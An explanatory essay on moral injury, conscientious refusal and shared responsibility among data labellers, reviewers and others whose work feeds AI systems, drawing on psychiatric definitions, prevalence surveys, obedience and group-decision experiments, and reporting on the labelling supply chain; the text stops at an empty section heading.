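# Moral injury and conscientious refusal among people whose work feeds AI systems

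## What moral injury, refusal and shared responsibility mean

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame, loss of trust or loss of meaning in someone who has done, failed to prevent, witnessed or been ordered to do something they believe is wrong. A psychiatrist first described it in soldiers, and researchers have since looked for it in nurses, police officers, journalists and social workers. It may also affect the many people AI systems depend on to label pictures and text, check what a model produces, investigate suspicious users or approve what a machine proposes. Each makes one judgment among many, and some of the results do harm. Some of these workers have refused tasks, resigned or spoken to the press, but few researchers have measured moral injury in them, so it is hard to tell whether many suffer from it.

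A hypothetical company sells software for finding vehicles in aerial photographs. A labeller draws boxes around cars and trucks in several hundred photographs a day. She knows what is in each picture, but nobody has told her whether the customer is, say, a traffic department or an air force. She can refuse a photograph, but the firm sends each one to several people and keeps the majority's answer, so the photograph still gets labelled if she refuses. A model trained on the boxes then marks vehicles in new photographs and passes on every mark that scores above a threshold an engineer chose. A reviewer looks at each mark for a few seconds and approves or rejects it. He can stop individual mistakes, but he does not know how often the labellers disagreed or what happens after he approves a mark. His manager knows the customer, the contract and the error rate, and she could halt the project until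 someone above her overruled her. The user knows exactly what the output is for and can decline to act on it, but he receives only a coordinate and a score.

Suppose the customer is an air force and the truck was an ambulance. The labeller, the reviewer, the manager and the user all contributed to the outcome, and most of them could truthfully say that they knew too little or could not have prevented it. How each of them feels afterwards may not match how much blame they deserve.

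### Two definitions

Jonathan Shay, who spent twenty years as a psychiatrist treating Vietnam veterans at a government clinic in Boston, brought the term into mental health in the 1990s. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) defines it by three elements, all of which must be present: the stakes are high, someone betrays what is right, and that person has legitimate authority. He took the idea from his patients' stories and from the *Iliad*, in which Agamemnon seizes the war prize of his best commander, Achilles, in front of the whole army. Under this definition, the injured person need not have done anything wrong. Shay's patients lost their trust in other people and came to expect harm, exploitation and humiliation from them, so they struck first, withdrew or deceived.

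Crystal Romero's account to DAV, an American veterans' charity, fits Shay's pattern closely. Romero worked on suicide prevention in the New Mexico Army National Guard. She saw a counterpart neglecting duties in ways that put vulnerable soldiers at risk. When she reported this, her supervisor answered that the person was related to someone high up. After she filed a formal complaint, she said, the Guard reassigned her support staff, and details she had disclosed while seeking mental health care spread around the office. She left the service with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and first heard of moral injury years later.

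Most researchers now start from a different definition, by the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) defines moral injury as the lasting psychological, biological, spiritual, behavioural and social impact of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deeply held moral beliefs. Shay illustrates it with a story he heard about a Marine sniper at Fallujah. The Marine found the enemy sniper in his scope and saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. He understood the rules to permit the shot, and his duty to the Marines under fire seemed to require it. He fired, and saw the round land. So a person can suffer moral injury without breaking any rule, which matters for workers whose tasks are legal and within company policy.

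Litz's group also proposed a mechanism, which Riedel, Kreh and colleagues (2022) summarise in *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury*. The act clashes with what the person believes about the world and about themselves. If they attribute it to something permanent and general ("I am a bad person") rather than to the circumstances, they feel shame. Shame makes them avoid other people, including those who might forgive them or offer a different reading of what happened. The isolation then deepens the shame. Early contact with forgiving people can interrupt this process.

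Shay regards the two accounts as complementary, differing mainly in who commits the violation. They also differ on how the body responds. In the studies of Vietnam veterans that Litz and his co-authors reviewed, atrocities were associated with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with the constant state of alarm typical of PTSD. Shay reports from his own patients that the body responds to betrayal by a leader much as it does to a physical attack. One event can produce both injuries, as when a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. Litz's later work covers both kinds, linking a person's own acts to shame and other people's acts to anger and lost trust.

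In the imagined company, the reviewer who approved the ambulance could have the first kind of moral injury, and the labeller could have the second if her employer had told her that the photographs were for traffic planning. It is uncertain how far the military evidence applies to the labeller. The 2009 review found that people who killed, or who failed to prevent a killing, generally fared worse than people in passive roles, but nobody in those studies was four steps removed from the event, with strangers and software in between.

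### Conditions that resemble it

Shay describes PTSD as responses that made sense while other people were trying to kill you and that persist after the danger has passed. A driver who survived a roadside bomb and still swerves around rubbish bags in his home town may feel no guilt. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* that a diagnosis of PTSD requires the person to re-experience the event and avoid reminders of it. Moral injury requires neither, but it always involves a judgment about right and wrong or about someone's worth. The two can overlap. Killing predicts PTSD symptoms even where the rules of war allowed it, and the same event can leave a person both frightened and ashamed.

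Secondary traumatic stress looks like PTSD but comes from what happened to others. For example, a therapist who treats torture survivors may begin to have nightmares like theirs. Shay lists repeated exposure to patients' accounts of atrocities among the difficulties of his profession. The therapist has done nothing wrong and may not feel that they have. People who watch violent video for a living can have similar nightmares, and these are not evidence of moral injury, though guilt about having left a video online might be.

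The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing, for cases in which a nurse knows the right thing to do but the institution makes it nearly impossible. For example, the doctors' decisions may require her to keep giving a dying patient painful treatment that she considers futile. Her distress may pass in a week, or it may drive her to complain. Some researchers think that if such situations recur, each one leaves a residue of distress, so the next begins from a higher level.

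VanderWeele and his co-authors want a broader meaning, under which moral distress is any distress from an experience that shakes a person's sense of right, wrong or goodness, and moral injury is the persistent form. This is tidy, but it loses the focus on institutions that Jameton wanted. He chose the term so that nurses could criticize the hospital, and he thought that talk of "dilemmas" excused the hospital. The narrow meaning suits workers in a long chain better, since many of them describe a constraint.

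Burnout can occur without any moral conflict. An insurance clerk whose caseload doubles can burn out while settling claims fairly. Researchers usually measure burnout as exhaustion together with detachment from the job, and it is correlated with moral injury. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* (Tao, Nieuwsma and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 309 hospital nurses in Florida, moral injury scores had a correlation of 0.55 with emotional exhaustion and 0.63 with PTSD symptoms. Moral injury scores therefore shared about 30% of their variation with exhaustion scores and about 40% with PTSD scores. These could be separate conditions, but they overlap enough that one could easily be mistaken for another.

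Some of the overlap may come from the questionnaires. *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies* (Fradley, Sirois and colleagues, 2025) tested a ten-item scale on 858 staff of an English hospital trust. Staff agreed most with the item about having been unable to do all the things they should have done, but someone who was overworked and not morally injured would agree with it too.

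### Counting events and counting harm

Researchers call an event that could cause moral injury a potentially morally injurious event. Many questionnaires, including the widely used Moral Injury Events Scale, record only whether people have experienced such events, while newer ones record symptoms. Most people who experience such an event do not develop lasting problems, so the two kinds of questionnaire give very different totals. Much of the confusion about how common moral injury is comes from mixing them up.

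The Moral Injury and Distress Scale covers both the event and the reactions to it. In the first part, respondents report whether something happened because of what they did, what they failed to do, or what they saw others do, and they describe the event in their own words. In the second part, they rate 18 reactions to that event over the past month, such as feeling guilty or withdrawing from others, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Totals range from 0 to 72, and 27 or more indicates "probable moral injury". A total of 27 is an average of 1.5 points per item, halfway between "a little bit" and "moderately".

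Shira Maguen and colleagues used this scale in a survey of 1,232 American combat veterans, health workers and first responders. Of these, 47.3% reported at least one potentially morally injurious event, but only 6.0% had probable moral injury. In *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) studied 645 people from the same survey who had described a genuine event. They used a statistical method to sort people by their pattern of answers into three groups, with minimal (74.7%), moderate (20.2%) and severe symptoms (5.1%, or 33 people). Everyone in the severe group and a quarter of the moderate group passed the cut-off of 27, which is roughly one in ten of the 645.

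Two members of the team read the written descriptions, kept 645 and threw out 279 because they were too vague or described something unrelated (one respondent had written about unachieved personal goals). With only tick-boxes, the team could not have caught those answers.

A second national survey found similar results. Litz, Walker and colleagues surveyed 3,002 veterans for *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), using a different instrument, the Moral Injury Outcome Scale. They found that 44.7% reported a potentially morally injurious event, during or outside military service, while 5.9% had moral injury and another 4.1% had a milder condition they call moral distress. Of those who named a worst event, only about one in seven chose something they had done or failed to do. The rest chose a wrong they had witnessed or suffered.

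The agreement between 5.9% and 6.0% is less impressive than it looks, because of how the cutoff was chosen. No clinical interview can establish who has moral injury, so Litz's team set the cutoff at one and a half standard deviations above the average score. A cutoff set this way leaves some people above it whatever the scale measures, about 7% in a bell-shaped distribution. In the cutoff's favour, veterans above it reported far more depression, suicidal thoughts and trouble in daily life than those below it.

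The claim that "half of veterans have moral injury" could easily arise from quoting the 44.7% or 47.3% figure without the word "potentially". That would overstate the number of injured people about eightfold. The error is larger in other occupations. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* (2024) pooled earlier studies and found an exposure rate of 67% across occupations on the Moral Injury Events Scale, and 88% among educators. The 88% figure does not mean that seven in eight educators are disabled by shame.

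However, symptom scales can also produce very different rates. The same meta-analysis puts clinically relevant signs of moral injury at 45% of health professionals on one symptom scale, many times the American survey figure. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury in Swedish military veterans* (2025) reports that of 504 Swedish veterans who had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, eight (1.6%) reached the cut-off. The pandemic may explain part of the health workers' figure, and who chose to answer may explain more, but the choice of scale and threshold clearly accounts for much of the difference. A percentage for any occupation means little unless the reader knows which scale produced it. None of the scales described here was originally developed for people who label data or review a model's output.

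### Illness or sound judgment

The third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the main American psychiatric handbook, counted guilt about behaviour required for survival as a symptom of PTSD, but the next revision dropped it. Shay complained in 2014 that the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, had rejected every diagnosis that even hinted that bad experiences in adulthood could damage good character.

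In December 2024 the association's board approved a small change to an existing category, "Religious or Spiritual Problem", which became "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem" in the September 2025 update. Under the new wording, moral problems include experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they, other people or institutions are good. *Defining Moral Injury* (2026) adds that the update noted a spectrum from moral dilemma through moral distress to moral injury.

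Harvard's Human Flourishing Program (2025), which worked for the change, announced it under a headline to the effect that the DSM now recognises moral injury. That description is generous, because the category is in a part of the manual for problems that may need a clinician's attention but, in the manual's words, "are not mental disorders". A doctor can record that a patient has a moral problem, but there is still no diagnosis of moral injury.

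Critics think even this is risky. They argue that a decent person ought to feel guilt after doing wrong, and that a clinical label makes that guilt look like a malfunction. *Moral orienting systems* (2026) argues that a diagnostic approach in organisations can present systemic failures as individuals' private troubles. It draws on the Dutch scholar Tine Molendijk, who argues that moral emotions are often accurate signs that an organisation is failing rather than distortions in the sufferer's thinking. If the employer of the reviewer who cannot forgive himself for the ambulance pays for his counselling and renews the contract, it treats his guilt as the problem, even though he was the only part of the process that detected the error.

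Litz and his co-authors anticipated this worry in 2009. They wrote that they wanted clinicians to stop ignoring moral distress, but did not want to medicalise it and were not arguing for a new diagnosis. Griffin and colleagues accept that acute moral distress can be healthy when it moves people to make amends or speak up, and they reserve treatment for distress that is chronic and disabling. VanderWeele's group concedes several of the dangers, including stigma, reliance on drugs and neglect of the circumstances behind the distress, and proposes that chaplains and counsellors share the care with doctors.

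The practical case for treatment is that some of these people are in serious trouble. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* reports that, in the 1,232-person survey, those with probable moral injury had about three times the odds of current suicidal thoughts, even after adjustment for mental health conditions. The argument that ordinary screening would miss them is weaker, because only three of the 33 people with severe symptoms in Griffin's analysis (9.1%) scored in the normal range for both PTSD and depression.

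The critics are right that the language has become more clinical. By 2025 Litz's team was calling moral injury a clinical syndrome and offering its figures as support for treating it as a "distinct clinical entity", or words very close to that. Still, the objection and the reply are mostly about different things. A score of 40 on a symptom scale shows how badly someone is doing, not whether they judged the event correctly, and a clinic that helps them sleep hasn't shown that they were wrong. The harm comes when an employer considers only the score.

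### Many hands

Whether the reviewer judges himself correctly depends partly on how much of the blame is his. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of assigning such blame "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, since that person may have known or controlled little. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, or everyone in it equally, because that obscures each individual's responsibility.

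Thompson instead defended holding people personally responsible if their act or omission helped cause the result and they acted free of ignorance and compulsion. By this standard the labeller has a good excuse, because her employer never told her the end use, though it is weaker if she could easily have asked and preferred not to. The manager has much less of an excuse. Thompson also rejected the idea that "someone else would have done it" clears anybody. That may be true of everyone in the chain, even though their combined work led to the burning of the ambulance.

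Thompson worried that blame would vanish, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a person who had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the instruments and automation that had confused them. The reviewer in the imagined company is in the same position. The log shows his name and records his click as the last human approval before the user's, but it doesn't show that he had only a few seconds to decide, or that he had learned to trust the machine after seeing thousands of correct marks.

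Thompson and Elish wrote about who is responsible and who gets blamed, while moral injury depends on what people believe about their own part. A labeller who contributed almost nothing to a death may grieve over it when a manager who contributed a great deal does not. Dividing the work could therefore protect people from moral injury by making each share feel negligible, which would also remove a reason to object. It could also cause moral injury if their work has consequences that they never agreed to and their employer hid, which is close to the betrayal Shay described.

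### Ways of saying no

A worker who thinks the system is doing harm can refuse a task, object internally, report the harm or resign. People often call all of these "speaking out", although some involve no speech.

Refusing a task means staying in the job but declining a particular piece of it. A labeller might skip a photograph for reasons of conscience, but if her software records this the same way as skipping a blurred image, nobody learns that she refused, and the photograph goes to someone else. Her motive makes the refusal conscientious; a colleague who skips the same photograph because it pays too little for the time it takes is not refusing on grounds of conscience. Whether a refusal changes anything depends on whether the person is pivotal, meaning that their choice alone would alter the outcome, and labellers seldom are.

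An internal objection goes to someone more senior while the work continues. The manager might write to her director that the error rate is too high for military use. The message alone doesn't stop the project, but it reaches someone who can. It also leaves a record, which makes it harder for the director to claim later that nobody knew.

Reporting, or whistleblowing, means taking evidence of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it, such as a compliance office, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. It often involves bypassing the people who made the decision. In practice, objecting and reporting are hard to separate. Romero first raised what looked like an ordinary workplace concern with her supervisor, then made a formal complaint when the supervisor would not act. The retaliation she describes followed the complaint.

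Resignation ends a person's part in the work. It counts as conscientious refusal when the reason is moral, and it can also serve as a report if the person publicly explains why they left. Outsiders learn nothing from a quiet resignation, and it may leave the organisation with fewer people inclined to object. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point more generally in 1970, when he distinguished "exit" from "voice" and warned that easy exit can remove the people who would otherwise have complained.

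These acts are not symptoms of moral injury. An engineer can resign on principle and be well, and a reviewer who has never objected to anything may be unable to sleep. Litz and his co-authors listed shame and the fear of rejection among the reasons veterans keep morally injurious events from their clinicians. People who hide such events from a clinician are unlikely to raise them with a manager, so the number of protests at a company is a poor guide to how many people its work has hurt.

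## Experiments on how people behave when responsibility is shared

Since the early 1960s, when Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale, psychologists have studied what happens when people divide up a harmful task. An experimenter told each participant to give a stranger an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The stranger was an actor and received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. In a later variation, the participant only administered the memory test, while an actor posing as another participant worked the switches. In that version, 37 of 40 (92.5%) stayed to the end.

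Milgram concluded that people find it easy to disregard their responsibility for an outcome when they are only one link in the chain that leads to it. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann found a similar pattern in Australia in 1974, when students who passed on the order to give a shock obeyed more often than students who had to press the switch.

Milgram's variation changed two things at once, however. The participant no longer touched the switches, and he also sat beside an apparently ordinary person who was willing to use them. Other people's example had a powerful effect in another of Milgram's variations, where two actors posing as fellow teachers refused partway through and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Some of the 92.5% may therefore have continued mainly because of the other teacher's example rather than the division of labour.

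It is also unclear how many participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's unpublished records in 2020 and found that those who were convinced of this were more likely to defy the experimenter. Jerry Burger's partial replication of 2009 doesn't settle the matter, because it repeated a version of the baseline and left out the variation with the divided task.

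### One of eight

A cleaner test would keep the act the same and change only the chance that one person's choice matters. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, came close with 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Each of the 124 people in the baseline group could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. They had watched a video of mice being gassed. The other 128 people chose in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who took the money got €10, but all eight mice would die if even one person took it.

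Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is modest, and one at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in 25 if the groups made no difference. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

The economists explain this by comparing expected payoffs. Let *c* be how much the deaths would bother someone, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them, and let *p* be the probability that the other seven all refuse the money. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth 0 if all the others refuse and −*c* otherwise, for an average of −(1 − *p*)*c*. So a person who cares only about consequences takes the money whenever *c* is less than 1/*p*. When such a person decides alone, *p* is 1, so they kill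 only if the death bothers them less than €10 would please them. In the group, if they think there is a one in ten chance that the others will all refuse, they kill unless the deaths bother them more than ten times as much as €10 would please them. Anyone who expects the others to reason this way must also lower their estimate of *p*, which gives them more reason to take the money.

Participants' answers fit this account. Those who thought it less likely that the other seven had refused took the money more often. Falk and colleagues found little sign that people who wanted the €10 had talked themselves into believing that refusal was pointless. When they repeated the experiment with donations to a children's cancer charity, they asked 87 outsiders, who had no money to gain from the choice itself, to estimate the same probability. The outsiders' estimates were about as high as the participants',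 and both were far too high. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may also have taken the money because they did not want to be the only one to go without.

A minority ignored the arithmetic. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were certain that their refusal would achieve nothing refused anyway.

The charity version gave a stronger result. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. In a surprise second round, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reran Falk and Szech's earlier mouse experiment on markets and traced its apparent moral decline to repetition. Repetition alone can't explain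 the decline in the charity groups, because people deciding alone also made the choice twice.

Every mouse in the mouse paper's group condition died, but this is weak evidence about human nature. The deaths were mainly due to the rule that one taker was enough to kill a group's mice. If people in groups had behaved exactly as people did alone, with 54% refusing, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%, and nearly every group would still have lost its mice. The share of takers was higher in groups (58.6%, compared with 46.0% alone), but this added few deaths.

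In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another, each knowing what the earlier people had done. Overall, 72.1% chose selfishly. While the donation was still intact, only about 32% took the money. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too, which cost the charity nothing further. In the first round, 43.3% of the people who went first chose selfishly, much like people deciding alone. In the second round, when most had seen the donation destroyed, 76.7% of those who went first did.

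These experiments measured what people chose, not whether people in groups felt less guilty. A person can think "it will happen anyway", take the money and still feel bad.

### Giving, relaying and carrying out orders

Emilie Caspar and her co-workers have asked people how responsible they feel, and have also tried to measure this indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone a fraction of a second later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter if they moved voluntarily than if something else moved their finger. A longer estimate is supposed to indicate a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions.

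Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could earn five cents by pressing a key that gave the victim a real, mildly painful shock. In half the trials the agent decided while the commander watched, and in the other half she followed the commander's orders. Agents rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. Commanders rated theirs at 81.5%. The agents' time estimates were consistent with their ratings, averaging 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders.

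The commanders' time estimates were nearly the same whether they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) or merely watched (475). The paper suggests that commanders said they felt responsible because they knew they ought to. But it acknowledges that commanders only spoke while agents moved their hands, and bodily movement is a large part of what the measure picks up. A more basic objection comes from a 2019 virtual reality study by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, who found just as much time compression without intentional action as with it, once they had matched what participants saw and heard. If they are right, the measure may track the perception of cause and effect, and the ratings are the safer evidence.

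It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible made participants crueller. In the first experiment, they ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In a second experiment with 33 women, they ordered fewer than they gave (31.3 against 36.3). Both differences were statistically significant.

Workers in a long chain are most like the person in the middle, who receives an order and passes it on. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared such intermediaries with commanders who chose freely, first with 40 participants in a brain scanner and then with 48 wearing electrodes. Intermediaries who relayed an order to a human agent felt about 56% responsible in both studies, compared with 81% and 76% for commanders who used a human agent. Time estimates did not differ between the roles. The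 scanner study also found no difference in brain responses to the victim's pain, but with usable data from 23 participants, it could reliably have detected only a large difference.

Some people refused even when they were intermediaries. Twelve of the 40 participants in the first study and 13 of the 48 in the second reported deliberately disobeying on some trials. Ten in each study did so to spare the victim, and the rest disobeyed both kinds of order. The brain results are least informative about the most consistent refusers, because the researchers needed several shocks per person to get a usable signal. They excluded 12 people from the scanner analysis for giving fewer than five shocks in at least one condition, and excluded 11 people's electrode data in the second study for the same reason.

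Refusing may feel different to people trained to obey. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians with military officer cadets and found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency than the civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to help someone. The study used the same kind of indirect measure, so this is at most a hint that soldiers can refuse an order without fully feeling that the refusal is their own.

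### Sharing with a machine

Caspar's second team also replaced the human agent with a simple robot that pressed the button on command. In the electrode study, commanders felt more responsible when they used the robot (86%) than a person (76%). In the scanner study, the ratings were almost identical, at 82% and 81%. Commanders may have nobody to share the blame with when a robot only presses a button, but a system that recommends decisions looks more like a colleague.

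*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 people recruited online, on how people assign responsibility when a person works with an AI system. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 put all of it on the person rather than the partner and 50 split it evenly.

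Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. In the first study, participants who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves an average of 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. In the third, these averages were 58.9 and 48.5. In the second study, participants judging someone else gave that person about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 54 with a human one, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. In the fourth, the effect appeared both when participants judged themselves and when they judged others. Participants judged themselves more gently than they judged others, but the effect remained.

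The paper attributes the effect to people seeing an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave those ratings just after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to match the other. The AI's perceived capacity for thought or feeling did not explain the effect.

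With a human partner, most people split responsibility fairly evenly, as one would expect when they had nothing to go on. Answers varied much more with an AI partner, although the average participant in the first study still gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility. Participants could not use the slider to assign responsibility to the bank's managers or the company that sold the software, so anyone who thought a machine could not be responsible at all had to blame the human. Nyilasy and colleagues mention moral injury as a possible danger for employees in such teams but did not measure it, and their participants had harmed nobody.

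A military experiment seems to show the opposite. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. In each scenario they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. Sometimes an AI gave them a recommendation. In the hard scenarios, where attacking endangered civilians and holding back endangered allies, they attacked about 60% of the time. After each decision they rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It also fell slightly when they had less time.

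The two results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. The Australian team compared an AI partner with a human partner, while the Belgian team compared an AI adviser with no adviser. Both findings would follow if people feel most responsible when they act alone, somewhat less with an AI, and least with another person. An experiment that used the same task for all three arrangements could test this, but neither team ran one.

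The cadets also made well over a hundred decisions and rated their own, while the online participants read one story about a mistake and had to decide whom to blame for it. Neither group faced real consequences, since both the bank and the bombs were imaginary. The drop among the cadets was small, about six points on a 200-point scale, and the type of scenario was the only factor the researchers reported as changing how often the cadets attacked.

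The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. In *Split-Second Decisions*, another drone experiment with cadets and officers, the AI sometimes gave plainly wrong advice, and participants followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often with its help. They felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, but their sense of responsibility seemed to recover when the advice was wrong. By contrast, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a study from the Australian Army's research centre, found that an AI that helped people see targets made no significant difference to whether they chose to shoot. The scenarios in that study were simple, and participants trusted what they could see for themselves.

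When real money is at stake, people still show some preference for blaming the human, but it has less effect. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people spend some of their own money to punish others who had acted selfishly, with or without advice. The punishers held a selfish person more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a human, as the bank experiments would predict, yet they punished both equally. Punishment depended more on what the advice recommended. People who had followed selfish advice were punished less than people who had received none, and those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished most. The paper also cites earlier work by the same team, in which people who took advice felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This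 is a reason to doubt that the self-blame in the bank stories would carry over to people who had actually done something.

Some people may even involve a machine so that they can share the blame with it. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with a recipient could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did so gave the recipient less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people, who find it morally harder to break a norm, involved the AI more often than selfish people did. Nils Köbis and colleagues have similarly found that people cheat more when they can delegate the cheating to a machine. In both cases people could choose whether to use the machine, but an employee whose firm assigns her an AI partner cannot.

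### When one refusal is enough

In the Bonn groups, everyone had to refuse for the mice to live. Many workplaces are similar. If a labeller skips a photograph, the software sends it to someone else. In other workplaces, a single refusal stops the work, at least for a while. The first arrangement weakens refusal as a check on the work, while the second strengthens it, and the difference can be large.

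Suppose any one of eight people can let a harm through, so one person's refusal prevents it only if the other seven also refuse. If each of the others has a 40% chance of letting it through, roughly the share who behaved selfishly alone in the charity experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.6⁷, or about 2.8%. If being in a group raises the others' rate to 58.3%, as it did in Bonn, that chance drops to about 0.2%. Adding people to the group makes each person's refusal less likely to matter, and people who believe this are more likely to go along.

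Suppose that 20 people each hold a veto, and that each independently refuses with probability 5%. The harm goes ahead only if all 20 let it through, so the group stops it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One person deciding alone would stop it 5% of the time. If sharing the decision cut each person's probability of refusing tenfold, to 0.5%, the group would still stop the harm about 9.5% of the time. That probability would have to fall almost twentyfold, to about 0.26%, before the group was no more likely to stop the harm than one person deciding alone.

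No experiment described here produced a fall that large. Refusals fell by a factor of about 1.3 with the mice, 1.4 with the charity and nearly 5 in Milgram's variation. None of these researchers tested people with vetoes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sharing responsibility weakens a check mainly when workers are interchangeable. When each worker can stop the process, sharing can strengthen the check even if everyone becomes much more passive. This depends largely on whether a veto is final. If a manager can send a rejected item to other reviewers until one approves it, the 20 reviewers are in the same position as the people in Bonn.

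The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues rarely do. They have the same training and the same boss, and they may all lack the same piece of information. At the extreme, all 20 refuse or approve together, so they stop the harm only 5% of the time and 19 of the vetoes are useless. More realistically, suppose the harm is hard to see nine times out of ten, and each person then refuses with probability 0.005. The tenth time it is obvious, and each refuses with probability 0.455. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the group now stops only about 19% of the harms, because most refusals occur when the harm is obvious and far fewer would be enough. Telling the reviewers what the work is for could help a great deal, while hiring a twenty-first would barely help.

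Interchangeable workers can stop a harm only if all of them refuse, so acting alike helps them. The people in Bonn who chose in sequence were more selfish on average than those who chose at the same time, yet two of their 30 groups saved the donation, while none of the 15 simultaneous groups did. Two is a small number, but if 72.1% of people had chosen selfishly, each independently of the others, a group of eight would have saved its donation only about once in 27,000 attempts. Knowing that the others had not chosen selfishly gave later participants a reason to do the same. Eight interchangeable workers who each refuse 60% of the time, independently, stop the harm 1.7% of the time. If they agree beforehand to refuse together or not at all, and refuse just as often, they stop it 60% of the time.

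## Annotators and red-teamers who train and test AI models

Annotators often don't know what they would be refusing, so they can't agree to refuse together. They label text, pictures and recordings so that a model can learn from the examples. Red-teamers attack a model as a hostile user would, to see what harmful things it will produce. Some people do both jobs, often for a contractor or through a website rather than for the company that owns the model. Many have described distress or anger about the work. Guilt about its purpose comes up much less often, perhaps because so few of them learn what it is.

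### Where knowledge of the end use disappears

A labelling task starts when a customer, such as an AI company or a university, needs examples. The person who designs the task usually knows what the model is for, but the instructions cover narrower matters, such as where to draw the box when a tree hides half of a truck.

The customer then hires an outsourcing firm with its own staff and managers, or posts the work on a crowd platform, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. Workers are often not told who the customer is. Figure Eight, a large crowd platform, let customers choose whether to identify themselves, and an account executive there told The Intercept (2019) that most stayed anonymous. Former workers said the platform usually gave them a reason for the task, for example that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognise it, but seldom told them who would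 receive the data, except in academic studies.

The worker sees a title, some examples and a price. The material may reveal little, because it arrives in fragments. Ismail (not his real name) left Somalia as a child and later transcribed Somali recordings in a Kenyan refugee camp for Appen, an Australian data company. In one clip somebody might be talking in a market, and in the next somebody might be worrying about security in the city. He and his friends used to ask each other what it was all about. Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name from him. He told his story to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose report, *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), is on the Pulitzer Center's website.

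Sometimes nobody knows the end use when the worker does the task. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets and sold them to other companies, so a recording transcribed this year could go to a new buyer much later. Subsidiaries add more layers between the worker and the end user. Marché Arends and Kathryn Cleary collected thousands of job postings from Mindrift, which recruits people for small AI training tasks. Mindrift belongs to Toloka, a formerly Russian-owned company with its own customers.

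### Sama's work for OpenAI

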